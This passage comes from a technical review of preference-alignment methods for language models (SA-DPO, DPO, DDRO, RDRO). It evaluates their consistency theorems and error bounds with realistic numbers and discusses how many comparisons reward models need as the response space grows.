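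The distance can be either the difference in meaning between the two texts, computed from their numerical representations, or the number of edits needed to turn one into the other. The constant $\tau$ sets the overall size of the margin.

Models trained with SA-DPO ranked test pairs more accurately than those trained with DPO or SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin and no reference policy. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, an 8-billion-parameter model correctly ranked 76.6% of the pairs with more distinct responses after DPO, 78.0% after SimPO and 79.0% after SA-DPO. On the fifth of pairs with the most similar responses, it correctly ranked 59.0%, 65.0% and 70.0%. The order was the same with a different model and a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, where SA-DPO was about two points ahead of DPO on both distinct and similar pairs. An AI judge preferred the answers generated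 after SA-DPO to those generated after DPO in 58.5% of direct comparisons.

These gains are useful, and it makes sense that the largest came on similar pairs, but it is less clear that they confirm the theory. In another test, with 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 while SA-DPO reached 0.003. But SA-DPO's margin is close to zero when the responses mean the same thing, and without a margin its loss is the same as DPO's. The two methods should have behaved almost alike, so something other than the margin may have differed between the runs. DPO had also learned to order most of these pairs, since a loss of 0.17 is far below that of random guessing.

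### How far the negative result reaches

In the proof of the theorem in *Mind the Gap*, the model that ranks responses incorrectly has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693, which is the loss of guessing. It looks good only in comparison with the other models in the class, none of which can do much better on the pair used in the proof. The summary on the conference website overstates this result by describing a model that looks perfect on the surrogate loss and still ranks responses incorrectly. A low absolute loss does limit the ranking error, because every wrongly ranked comparison has a loss of at least 0.693. The share of errors is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.693, so a loss of 0.17 allows at most 25% errors. This bound is weak when labels are noisy. If every pair splits 60 to 40, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.673, and the bound allows 97% errors when the true figure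 is 40%.

It is also doubtful that neural networks satisfy the equicontinuity assumption. If a network separates two responses by any amount, doubling the weights of its last layer doubles the difference, and repeated doubling makes it arbitrarily large. A class with unlimited scores therefore contains no pair of the kind the proof needs. Mohri and Zhong rely on unlimited scores when they explain why margins work well for language models. They also prove that DPO ranks correctly in the limit of zero loss if the data contain finitely many pairs, the labels never contradict each other and the model can separate all the pairs with scores of any size. Response spaces are also finite if responses have a maximum length, so there is always a smallest separation and $\varepsilon$ cannot go to zero. However, the smallest separation among $10^{50}$ responses could still be small enough to make the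 resulting bound useless.

The theorem is more convincing as a description of limited training than of what networks can represent. Developers train for a few passes over the data, often adjust only a small set of added weights, and penalize distance from the reference policy. These practices keep score differences small. If training can separate a pair by at most 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, ranking the pair in the wrong order adds no more than 0.05 to its loss. Training can easily leave an error that adds so little loss uncorrected when larger reductions are available from thousands of other pairs.

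Such an error hardly matters between two paraphrases of the same answer, and the ranking error exaggerates the problem there because it counts all pairs equally. But responses can look alike and still differ in something important, such as a dose of 5 mg instead of 50 mg. DPO's accuracy of 59% on the most similar pairs in UltraFeedback is not far above chance, which fits this account. But labels on similar pairs are probably noisier too, which could also explain the low accuracy, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

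## A consistency theorem evaluated with realistic numbers

Two recent methods try to avoid the wrong limits of Bradley-Terry training by using no preference model. The first is Higuchi and Suzuki's direct density ratio optimization (DDRO). Its successor is relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), which Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*. Both methods come with a consistency proof and an explicit error bound, so one can evaluate the bounds with realistic numbers, though neither paper does. The worked examples and numerical estimates below apply the papers' formulas but are this report's own, as are criticisms of the proofs unless a source is named.

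### What the two methods converge to

Both methods train on single responses, each labelled good or bad, so they don't need comparisons. For a prompt $x$, let $p_+(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of the responses labelled good and $p_-(y\mid x)$ the distribution of those labelled bad. The aim is a policy equal to $p_+$. Takahashi and colleagues call $p_+$ the "true human preference", but explain that they mean only the distribution that an annotator's labels define.

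Both papers assume that the reference policy is a mixture of the two distributions,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\alpha\,p_+(y\mid x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_-(y\mid x),$$

with the same $\alpha$ for every prompt. This would be true if the reference policy wrote all the responses and annotators labelled the same share of them good on each prompt.

By Bayes' rule, the target is then

$$p_+(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{\alpha}.$$

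A perfectly trained policy therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by its approval rate and divides by the average approval rate. This is a modest change, since no response can become more than twice as likely if half of all labels are good. At that average, if the reference policy gives a harmful response 10% of the time and 5% of annotators mistakenly label it good, the trained policy still gives it 1% of the time, even with unlimited data.

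Developers with comparison data can split each pair into one good and one bad response. If both responses are independent draws from the reference policy, $p_+(y\mid x)$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times twice the Borda count of $y$, so the target again depends on which alternatives the annotators saw. DDRO also treats cycles as DPO does. In Higuchi and Suzuki's three-response cycle, each response wins half of its comparisons. If the three are equally likely under the reference policy, $p_+$ equals that policy, so both methods leave the policy unchanged. DDRO counts as consistent here because its target is the distribution of good responses, which does not reflect the cycle.

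### The DDRO loss

DDRO estimates the ratio $g^*=p_-/p_+$, which is high for responses that annotators tend to reject. Dividing the mixture assumption by $p_+$ and rearranging gives

$$g^*=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_+}-\alpha\right).$$

The only unknown on the right is $p_+$. Putting the policy $\pi$ in its place gives the ratio that the policy implies,

$$g_\pi=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\alpha\right),$$

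and $g_\pi$ equals $g^*$ exactly when $\pi$ equals $p_+$. To measure how far apart the two ratios are, Higuchi and Suzuki use a Bregman divergence. For a strictly convex function $f$, this is the vertical gap at $g^*$ between the curve and its tangent at $g_\pi$:

$$f(g^*)-f(g_\pi)-f'(g_\pi)\,(g^*-g_\pi).$$

The gap is zero only if the two ratios are equal. Nobody knows $g^*$, but the average of this expression over good responses can still be estimated from the labels. The term $f(g^*)$ does not depend on the policy and can be dropped. The other term with $g^*$ is a product, and since $p_+\cdot p_-/p_+=p_-$, averaging it over good responses is the same as averaging $f'(g_\pi)$ over bad ones. With $f(u)=u\log u-(1+u)\log(1+u)$, what remains is

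$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDRO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[\log(1+g_\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_-}\big[\log(1+1/g_\pi)\big].$$

This is logistic regression again, now for a classifier that tells good responses from bad ones. The full method also penalizes moving away from the reference policy, but the consistency theorem sets that penalty to zero.

### Gradient spikes and an altered loss

Higuchi and Suzuki found that training on this loss was unstable, with sudden spikes in the gradient. A likely cause is the loss on bad responses. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it is $-\log(1-w/2)$, where $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. This loss goes to infinity as $w$ approaches 2. For a response of 100 tokens, $w$ reaches 2 if the probability of each token rises by 0.7% on average. Training lowers the probability of bad responses, but it also raises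 the probability of good responses, which are often similar, so increases of this size must be common.

Takahashi and colleagues attribute the spikes to $p_-/p_+$ growing without limit where good and bad responses hardly overlap. However, with $\alpha$ at 0.5, the weight on a response's gradient stays bounded as $g_\pi$ grows. It instead grows without limit as $g_\pi$ approaches zero on a bad response.

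To stop the spikes, Higuchi and Suzuki apply $S(u)=\log\sigma(u)$ to the loss of each response. They also leave the penalty out of the gradient, so it has no effect on training. The consistency theorem covers neither change. Takahashi and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds for the altered loss, and a small example shows that consistency can actually fail.

Suppose the reference policy gives responses $A$ and $B$ equal probability, and annotators label $A$ good 60% of the time and $B$ 40%. Then 60% of good responses are $A$, and that is the target. Let $q$ be the probability that the trained policy gives to $A$. Up to a factor of two, the original loss is

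$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.6$, as it should be. The altered loss is

$$-0.6\log(1+q)-0.4\log(2-q),$$

which is lowest at $q=0.8$. If $A$'s share of the good responses is $p$, the minimum is at $3p-1$, so from two thirds upward the policy produces nothing but $A$. More data cannot correct this. A developer may well like the sharper policy better, but consistency is no reason to choose it.

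### The RDRO loss

RDRO estimates a different ratio, $w^*=p_+/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. By the mixture assumption this is never more than $1/\alpha$, whereas $p_-/p_+$ has no upper limit. The policy's version of the ratio is simply $w=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The same Bregman divergence, this time averaged over responses from the reference policy, gives the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log(1+w)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[\log(1+1/w)\big].$$

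Takahashi and colleagues then use the mixture assumption to replace the first average with $\alpha$ times an average over good responses plus $1-\alpha$ times an average over bad ones. With $N$ good and $M$ bad responses, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RDRO}}(\pi)=\frac1N\sum_{\text{good}}\big[(1+\alpha)\log(1+w)-\log w\big]+\frac{1-\alpha}{M}\sum_{\text{bad}}\log(1+w).$$

The loss on a good response is lowest at $w=1/\alpha$, so training stops raising the response's probability there. When $\log w$ changes by a small amount, the loss on any response changes by at most the same amount. This bound removes the cause of DDRO's spikes without an extra function $S$. The method has no separate penalty because $\alpha$ already limits how far the policy moves.

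### When the mixture assumption fails

The share of good responses is unlikely to be constant across prompts, since some prompts are easy and the model usually fails on others. As an example of a varying share, suppose two prompts are equally common, and the reference policy gives response $A$ or $B$ with equal probability on each. On the easy prompt, nearly all responses are good. On the hard prompt, $A$ is occasionally good and $B$ never is. Half of all labels are good, so the developer sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. Minimizing each loss with unlimited data gives the following probabilities of $A$.

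| Prompt | $A$ labelled good | $B$ labelled good | Target $p_+(A)$ | DDRO, original loss | RDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 80% | 56% | 60% | 55% |
| Hard | 20% | 0% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

On the hard prompt, DDRO still gives the bad response 40% of the time, no matter how much data it has. RDRO comes close to the target on both prompts. One example does not show that it always will, but the result is consistent with Takahashi and colleagues' report that RDRO's results changed little when they varied $\alpha$.

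The other half of the assumption, that the reference policy wrote the responses, fails in both papers' experiments. Most of their data come from UltraFeedback, whose responses a pool of other models wrote. In that case both losses aim at

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\frac{p_+}{\alpha p_++(1-\alpha)p_-},$$

apart from the requirement that probabilities add up to one. The policy still raises the responses that annotators approve of, which is sensible. But it no longer converges to $p_+$, and the theorems say nothing about how good this other limit is.

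### DDRO's error bound

Suppose now that all the assumptions hold. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest training loss satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[(\hat\pi-p_+)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2m_+^2\mu}\Big[4\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)\big(\mathcal{R}_N(\mathcal{H})+\mathcal{R}_M(\mathcal{H})\big)+\inf_{\pi\in\mathcal{H}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Breg}}(\pi)\Big].$$

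The left side is the average squared difference between the trained policy's probability for a good response and the target probability. The outer average is over random datasets. On the right, $m_+$ is the smallest probability that $p_+$ gives to any response it can produce. The constant $\mu$ is the lowest curvature of $f$, and $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ is the steepest slope of the loss, both over the range of ratios that the model class allows. The theorem requires this range to be bounded and the slope to be finite. The last term is the smallest Bregman divergence that any policy in the class $\mathcal{H}$ can reach, which is zero if $\mathcal{H}$ contains $p_+$.

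The amount of data comes in through $\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H})$, the Rademacher complexity of the model class:

$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{H})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{\pi\in\mathcal{H}}\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\pi(y_i\mid x_i)\right|\right].$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, decided by a fair coin toss. The formula measures how closely the best policy in the class can match its probabilities to the tosses, and the theorem takes the larger of the values for good and bad responses. A class that can match these random tosses well can also fit the noise in a dataset. If the class contains a single policy, it can't adapt to the tosses, and the complexity is at most about $1/\sqrt n$. If the class can set every probability to 0 or 1 freely, it can choose 1 wherever the coin gives $+1$ and 0 elsewhere, and the complexity stays near one half however large $n$ is. Both papers assume that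 the complexity falls like $1/\sqrt n$, as it usually does for classes of limited flexibility.

If each token of a 100-token response has probability one half, the response has probability $2^{-100}$, about $10^{-30}$. The smallest response probability $m_+$ is at most this, so the factor $1/m_+^2$ is at least about $10^{60}$. With the other constants set to 1 and $\mathcal{R}_n$ to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound is at least about $10^{60}/\sqrt n$, which is still above $10^{56}$ with 40 million labels. Since the squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous below roughly $10^{120}$ samples.

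The choice of $2^{-100}$ favors DDRO. There are $10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. If $p_+$ assigns each one a nonzero probability, the least likely has a probability of at most $10^{-500}$.

Setting the other constants to 1 is reasonable because two of them roughly cancel. If no response has a probability above $10^{-30}$, the complexity cannot exceed $10^{-30}$ either. The proof also depends on the slope of the loss with respect to the probability $\pi$, which is around $1/\pi$, or $10^{30}$. The product of the complexity and the slope is about $1/\sqrt n$.

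### An error measure that hardly sees long responses

The left side of the bound is also a problem, because it can be tiny even for a bad policy. If neither the trained policy nor $p_+$ gives any response a probability above $2^{-100}$, every squared difference is at most $2^{-200}$, which is less than $10^{-60}$. This is true before any training, and even for a policy that shares no responses with $p_+$ and produces only text that annotators reject. In this case, the bound rules out nothing until it falls below $10^{-60}$, which takes about $10^{240}$ samples.

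The measured error can be much larger for short answers. If 60% of the good answers to a question are "yes" and the rest are "no", a policy that says "yes" half the time has an error of 0.01. When a dataset mixes yes-or-no questions with requests for essays, the measured error therefore comes almost entirely from the yes-or-no questions.

The factor of $10^{60}$, by contrast, comes from a loose step in the proof and is easy to remove. The exact difference between the two ratios is

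$$g_\pi-g^*=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p_+-\pi)}{(1-\alpha)\,\pi\,p_+}.$$

Higuchi and Suzuki replace $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with its lower limit $\alpha m_+$ and the product $\pi p_+$ in the denominator with 1. But the mixture assumption also says that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\ge\alpha p_+$ for each response, which lets $p_+$ cancel:

$$|g_\pi-g^*|\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{|\pi-p_+|}{\pi}.$$

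This bound does not contain $m_+$. It also limits the relative error, which is much more informative than the absolute error because a policy that makes a response ten times too likely has a large relative error however unlikely the response is.

The improvement matters for the comparison with RDRO, whose main theoretical selling point is that its bound lacks $m_+$. With the step repaired and $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor in front of DDRO's bound is $2/\mu$ and RDRO's is $4/\mu$, though the two values of $\mu$ may differ. RDRO does have a theoretical advantage, but it comes from something other than the absence of $m_+$.

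### RDRO's error bound and its proof

For RDRO, Takahashi and colleagues prove

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_+}\big[(\hat\pi-p_+)^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{\alpha\mu}\Big[\inf_{\pi\in\mathcal{H}}\mathcal{L}(\pi)+4\,C_{\mathrm{Lip}}\big(\alpha\mathcal{R}_N(\mathcal{H})+(1-\alpha)\mathcal{R}_M(\mathcal{H})\big)\Big],\qquad C_{\mathrm{Lip}}=L_1+\frac{L_2}{\alpha},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the averaged Bregman divergence and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the steepest slopes of its two parts. With the constants set to 1 and the complexity to $1/\sqrt n$, the bound is $1/\sqrt n$, an enormous improvement on $10^{60}/\sqrt n$. The error measure is the same, though. For long responses the error is below $10^{-60}$ from the start, so the bound still says nothing until about $10^{120}$ samples.

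Appendix D of the paper contains the full proof, and it shows where the useful information gets lost. The first part limits the error in the ratio,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w-w^*)^2\big]\le\frac2\mu\,\mathcal{L}(\pi).$$

This is useful because it shows whether the policy has raised and lowered the probabilities of responses by about the right factors. The proof then converts the ratio into a probability by writing $\pi-p_+=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w-w^*)$, which produces a factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^2$. Replacing this factor with 1, as the proof does, is valid because probabilities are at most 1, but for a 100-token response the true factor is about $10^{-60}$.

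There is also trouble with the constants. For the logistic loss, $L_1$ is 1, because the slope of $\log(1+w)$ is never steeper than that. The other part is $\log(1+1/w)$, with a slope of size

$$\frac{1}{w(1+w)}.$$

This grows without limit as $w$ goes to zero, so $L_2$ is infinite unless every policy in the class keeps $w$ above some fixed positive number. But training is meant to push $w$ toward zero on bad responses. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 100-token response by 10%, $w$ is about 0.000027 and the slope is about 38,000. If it halves each token's probability, the slope is about $10^{30}$.

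The same expression is the curvature of $f$, and $\mu$ is the smallest value of that curvature. The curvature goes to zero as $w$ grows, so $\mu$ is zero unless the class also has an upper limit on $w$. Takahashi and colleagues show that the loss on a good training response stops pushing $w$ at $w=1/\alpha$, but that does not restrict $w$ on responses outside the dataset. DDRO's theorem at least states that the ratios must stay within a bounded interval, while RDRO's theorem assumes the constants exist without stating what this requires of the policy.

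Another step in Appendix D looks like an error. When the proof introduces the Rademacher complexity, it combines the slope of the loss with respect to the ratio $w$ with the complexity of the probabilities $\pi$. The ratio is the probability divided by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so a factor of up to $10^{30}$ is missing. Taken literally, the step implies that a single label of each kind would be enough for a nearly perfect fit in a class where no response has a probability above $10^{-30}$, because the complexity of that class is below $10^{-30}$ at any sample size. The proof also analyzes a training loss that nobody could compute, because it contains the unknown $w^*$, instead of the loss that RDRO minimizes.

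### A repaired bound for RDRO

These faults seem fixable, and fixing them brings the numbers down to earth. The idea is to work with $\log w$ throughout, because the slope of RDRO's actual training loss with respect to $\log w$ is at most 1. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, that the data contain $n$ good and $n$ bad responses, and that the class contains the target and keeps $w$ at or below 2. Then $\mu$ is $1/6$. Let the Rademacher complexity of $\log w$ be $C/\sqrt n$. The standard argument limits the excess loss to $4(1+\tfrac12)\,C/\sqrt n$, and multiplying by $2/\mu=12$ gives

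$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(w-w^*)^2\big]\le\frac{72\,C}{\sqrt n}.$$

The untrained policy has $w=1$ everywhere, and its error on this measure is at most 1, so the bound becomes informative only at about $5{,}200\,C^2$ labels of each kind. That is about 5,200 labels if $C=1$ and 520,000 if $C=10$, and real datasets reach these sizes. Having an informative bound at these sizes is also RDRO's real advantage over DDRO, because the slope of DDRO's original loss is unbounded even with respect to $\log w$.

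The result now depends on $C$, which grows with how far the policy can move log-probabilities and how many independent ways it can move them. Both can be large for a language model. If the policy could change each response's probability separately, the complexity would not fall like $1/\sqrt n$.

DDRO's proof relies on a lemma from *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020), a paper that also describes how flexible models can fail. The true ratio depends on both distributions, but a finite sample rarely contains the same point twice. A neural network can therefore push its estimated ratio as high as possible on the points from one sample without increasing the loss on the other. Kato and Teshima call this train-loss hacking. They found that capping the ratio doesn't prevent it, because the network's estimates settle at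 the cap.

RDRO's ratio has a cap of this kind at $1/\alpha$. Its training loss is minimized when $w$ is $1/\alpha$ on every good response in the dataset and zero on every bad one, whatever the policy does elsewhere. A policy could achieve this and otherwise copy the reference policy. With about 16,000 responses of probability $2^{-100}$, the two policies would differ by roughly $10^{-26}$ in total probability, and no user would notice the training. Kato and Teshima's correction stops part of the loss from dropping below a floor that it could never cross with unlimited data, but neither DDRO nor RDRO includes it. In practice, a low learning rate, a single pass over the data, and the network's tendency to treat similar responses alike probably prevent such memorization. The theorems do not model the first two, and they account for the third only through the complexity term.

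### What the experiments found

Higuchi and Suzuki used the altered loss to train four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, three from the Pythia family and LLaMA 7B, for one pass over each dataset. The first dataset, UF-G, is a subset of UltraFeedback filtered for helpfulness. Takahashi and colleagues count 6,088 good and 9,644 bad responses in it. On this dataset, Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO with two other methods for single labels, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which is based on a psychological model of how people weigh gains and losses, and binary classifier optimization (BCO).

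DDRO had the best score for all four models on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, though its lead over BCO was only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. On AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's, KTO's length-corrected win rates were between 66% and 74%, and DDRO's were between 53% and 60%. The paper says that KTO "slightly outperforms DDRO", but the gap was 14 to 15 points for every model. KTO's learning rate was ten times as high as DDRO's, which may explain part of the gap.

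The second dataset was a paired version of UltraFeedback. Hugging Face's *Preference datasets* lists a version with about 63,100 rows. DPO trained on the pairs, while DDRO trained on the same responses as single labels. DDRO won on AlpacaEval by 4 to 8 points, with win rates of 60% to 67% against 56% to 59% for DPO. This is the best evidence for DDRO in the paper, because DDRO won even though splitting the pairs discards information. Differences on the other tests were small, and the Pythia models scored close to chance on some of them, including 24% to 26% on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

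Takahashi and colleagues used newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, and ran each experiment three times. They trained on UF-G and on a mixture of three datasets with 6,750 good and 6,750 bad responses. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates, in percent, against GPT-4 Turbo. These rates are much lower than those in the DDRO paper, where the baseline seems to have been a far weaker model.

| Dataset | Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
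|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-G | KTO | 5.2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| UF-G | DDRO | 5.4 | 7.9 | 12.1 | 15.7 |
| UF-G | RDRO | 5.6 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
| Mixture | KTO | 5.3 | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 |
| Mixture | DDRO | 5.2 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 17.3 |
| Mixture | RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |
| Mixture | DPO | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

On UF-G, RDRO came first for every model. Its lead over the other two methods was statistically significant for both Llama models, and its largest gain over DDRO was 1.7 points. On the mixture, RDRO and DDRO were roughly tied. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the mixture is easier because it contains both a good and a bad response to every prompt, whereas UF-G has only one or the other for each prompt. KTO's results for Llama 8B on UF-G are somewhat suspect. After that training run, Llama 8B scored 19% on a set of hard reasoning tasks, compared with 67% after KTO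 on the mixture, so the run may have damaged the model.

Takahashi and colleagues also tracked how far each method moved Llama 8B from its reference policy on UF-G. DDRO greatly changed the probabilities of both good and bad responses, although its gradients appeared stable. RDRO had larger gradients, but they did not explode, and it moved the policy less. The new loss therefore appears to work as its designers intended, and its bounded slope explains why without appealing to consistency.

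DPO was trained on the mixture as pairs, with the same number of responses as RDRO. It beat RDRO on both Qwen models, by 1.8 and 3.6 points, and lost on both Llama models, by 2.7 and 1.1. The comparison is not quite fair, as Takahashi and colleagues say, because pairs carry more information than single labels. Still, at this dataset size DPO, the inconsistent method, was ahead on two of the four models. Neither paper reports training the same model on increasing amounts of data from one source, which would have been the most direct test of a claim about convergence.

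## How many comparisons a large response space requires

The number of comparisons a reward model or DPO needs depends on how many independent things about preferences it has to learn. The constant $C$ in the repaired bound for RDRO depends on this too.

### Responses as unrelated items

Suppose first that responses have nothing in common, so each has its own score. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 100 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses to every prompt. Ranking $m$ unrelated items takes at least $m-1$ comparisons. With fewer, the items fall into at least two groups with no comparison between them, and raising every score in one group by the same amount would not change the probability of any label. Even if only two tokens made sense at each position, a single prompt would have more 26-token responses than SynPref-40M has pairs.

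The practical requirement is higher. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) reports that estimating $m$ scores from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of $m\log m$ comparisons, and that the best known method uses on the order of $m(\log m)^3$. One reason is that it takes about $\tfrac12 m\ln m$ random pairs to include every item at least once. A chatbot leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models easily meets this requirement, but a preference dataset typically has one comparison for every two responses. This contrast somewhat exaggerates the problem, because nobody needs to rank answers to different prompts against each other, and one comparison does connect the two answers to the same prompt. But that comparison gives no information about the other possible answers to that prompt, or about any answer to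 a new one.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give matching upper and lower bounds for unrelated items that depend on which pairs the dataset compares. With infinite data, any set of comparisons that connects all the items is enough to rank them, but only because the Bradley-Terry model ties win rates to scores. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that a connected set can fail under weaker assumptions. For example, suppose annotators compare every response only with response $c$, and the better response wins 75% of the time however much better it is. All responses better than $c$ then have the same win rate, and no amount of data can rank them.

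### Scores that are linear in known features

Learning therefore has to rely on structure that responses share. The simplest example is the linear score that Zhu and colleagues analyze, $r(x,y)=\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, with $d$ known features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\theta$. In a language model, the features are usually the outputs of the last hidden layer. Every label helps estimate the same $d$ weights.

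The error in this theory is the mean squared error of the predicted score gaps on the pairs in the dataset:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[(\hat\theta-\theta)\cdot\big(\phi(x_i,y_i^+)-\phi(x_i,y_i^-)\big)\Big]^2.$$

The upper bound is of order $d/n$, and no method achieves a better order in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the hardest cases, any method's policy falls short of the best average reward by at least an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$.

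Many models with about 8 billion parameters have $d=4{,}096$ features in the last layer. With 60,000 comparisons, $d/n$ is about 0.07, which gives a typical error of 0.26 in the score gap. For a pair that splits 60 to 40, a true gap of 0.405, such a model would typically predict a share between 54% and 66% for the preferred response.

That calculation ignores the constant, which is at least 4 for ordinary logistic regression because the variance of a yes-or-no label is at most one quarter. In the classical asymptotic formula, this bound limits how much information each label provides about the gap, so the squared error is at least about $4d/n$.

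| Comparisons | $d/n$ | $4d/n$ | Typical error in the score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 60,000 | 0.068 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 40 million | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |

With 60,000 comparisons, the typical error is larger than the true gap on a 60-to-40 pair. The first row understates the error because the formula assumes many more comparisons than features. Below about $2d$ comparisons, or 8,200 here, a linear score can usually fit even coin-toss labels perfectly. Reducing the typical error to 0.2, about five percentage points on a close pair, requires 100 comparisons per feature, or about 410,000 for 4,096 features.

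### Scores that use only a few features

The count falls if most features are irrelevant to what people prefer. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, though nobody knows which ones. With the same measure of error as in the linear case, they show that the best achievable rate is of order

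$$\frac{k\log(d/k)}{n}.$$

The factor $k$ comes from estimating the weights, and the logarithm from identifying which features matter. Their lower bound contains the rank of the data in place of $d$, so if the compared responses differ in only 500 independent directions, the bound uses 500, however many features the model has.

With $k=50$, $d=4{,}096$ and 60,000 comparisons, the rate gives about 0.004, a typical error of 0.06. This is about a nineteenth of the squared error in the linear case. The proven bound is much less encouraging, because it has a large constant in front:

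$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma^2\le\frac{24\,\omega^2}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{k\log(d/k)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\quad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta.$$

Here $\omega$ and $\gamma$ measure the steepest slope and the lowest curvature of the loss. If the weights and the feature differences both have length at most 1, Yao and colleagues give values of 0.73 and 0.10, which makes the factor about 1,280. At 95% confidence the bound is then 4.8, which is vacuous because the squared error cannot exceed 4. A model that scores all responses equally has a squared error of at most 1, and the bound falls below 1 only with about 286,000 comparisons or more. Most of the factor probably comes from the proof. If the developer knew which 50 features matter, the asymptotic formula would give an error of about 0.003.

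The estimator behind this bound is also impossible to compute at this size, since it has to fit a model to each of about $10^{116}$ sets of 50 features. In practice, practitioners add a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an $\ell_1$ penalty), which sets many weights to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ for this method. In the example that is 0.08, slightly worse than the linear rate that ignores sparsity. The rate improves to $k\log d/n$, or 0.007, if no small group of features is nearly a combination of others. Features from a language model tend to be correlated, so this condition may well fail.

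### Smooth scores and neural networks

A neural network can learn scores that are not linear in any features known beforehand. The usual assumption is then that the true score is smooth, with roughly $\beta$ bounded derivatives. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the squared error of a suitably sized network falls like

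$$n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

up to logarithms, where $d$ is the number of inputs. Their error is the squared error in the scores themselves, summed over all responses and averaged over prompts, so it includes responses that are rare in the data.

However, the theorem assumes smoothness only across prompts. Each response on a fixed list has a score that varies smoothly with the prompt, but the theorem assumes no relationship between the scores of different responses. The bound contains the square root of the number of responses $m$ and the inverse of a constant that measures how thoroughly annotators compare the responses with each other. That constant cannot exceed $2/(m-1)$, so even after dividing the total error by $m$, a factor of about $\sqrt m/2$ remains. The theorem suits a recommendation system with ten options, but for $10^{500}$ responses the factor is about $10^{250}$.

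The theorem by Sun and colleagues is closer to how reward models work. It assumes a fixed, known embedding that turns every prompt and response into $d$ numbers, and a true score that is a smooth function of those numbers. The error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, capped so that a few overconfident predictions cannot dominate it. The rate is $n^{-(1+\alpha)\beta/((1+\alpha)\beta+d)}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant describing how regular the preference probabilities are.

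Both rates get much worse as the dimension grows. The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must increase to halve each bound, with $\beta=2$, $\alpha=1$ and logarithms ignored. For a linear score, the factor is 2 in every row.

| Dimension $d$ | Luo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 128 | 11 |
| 20 | 4,096 | 64 |
| 100 | $4.5\times10^{15}$ | 67 million |
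| 4,096 | about $10^{617}$ | more than $10^{308}$ |

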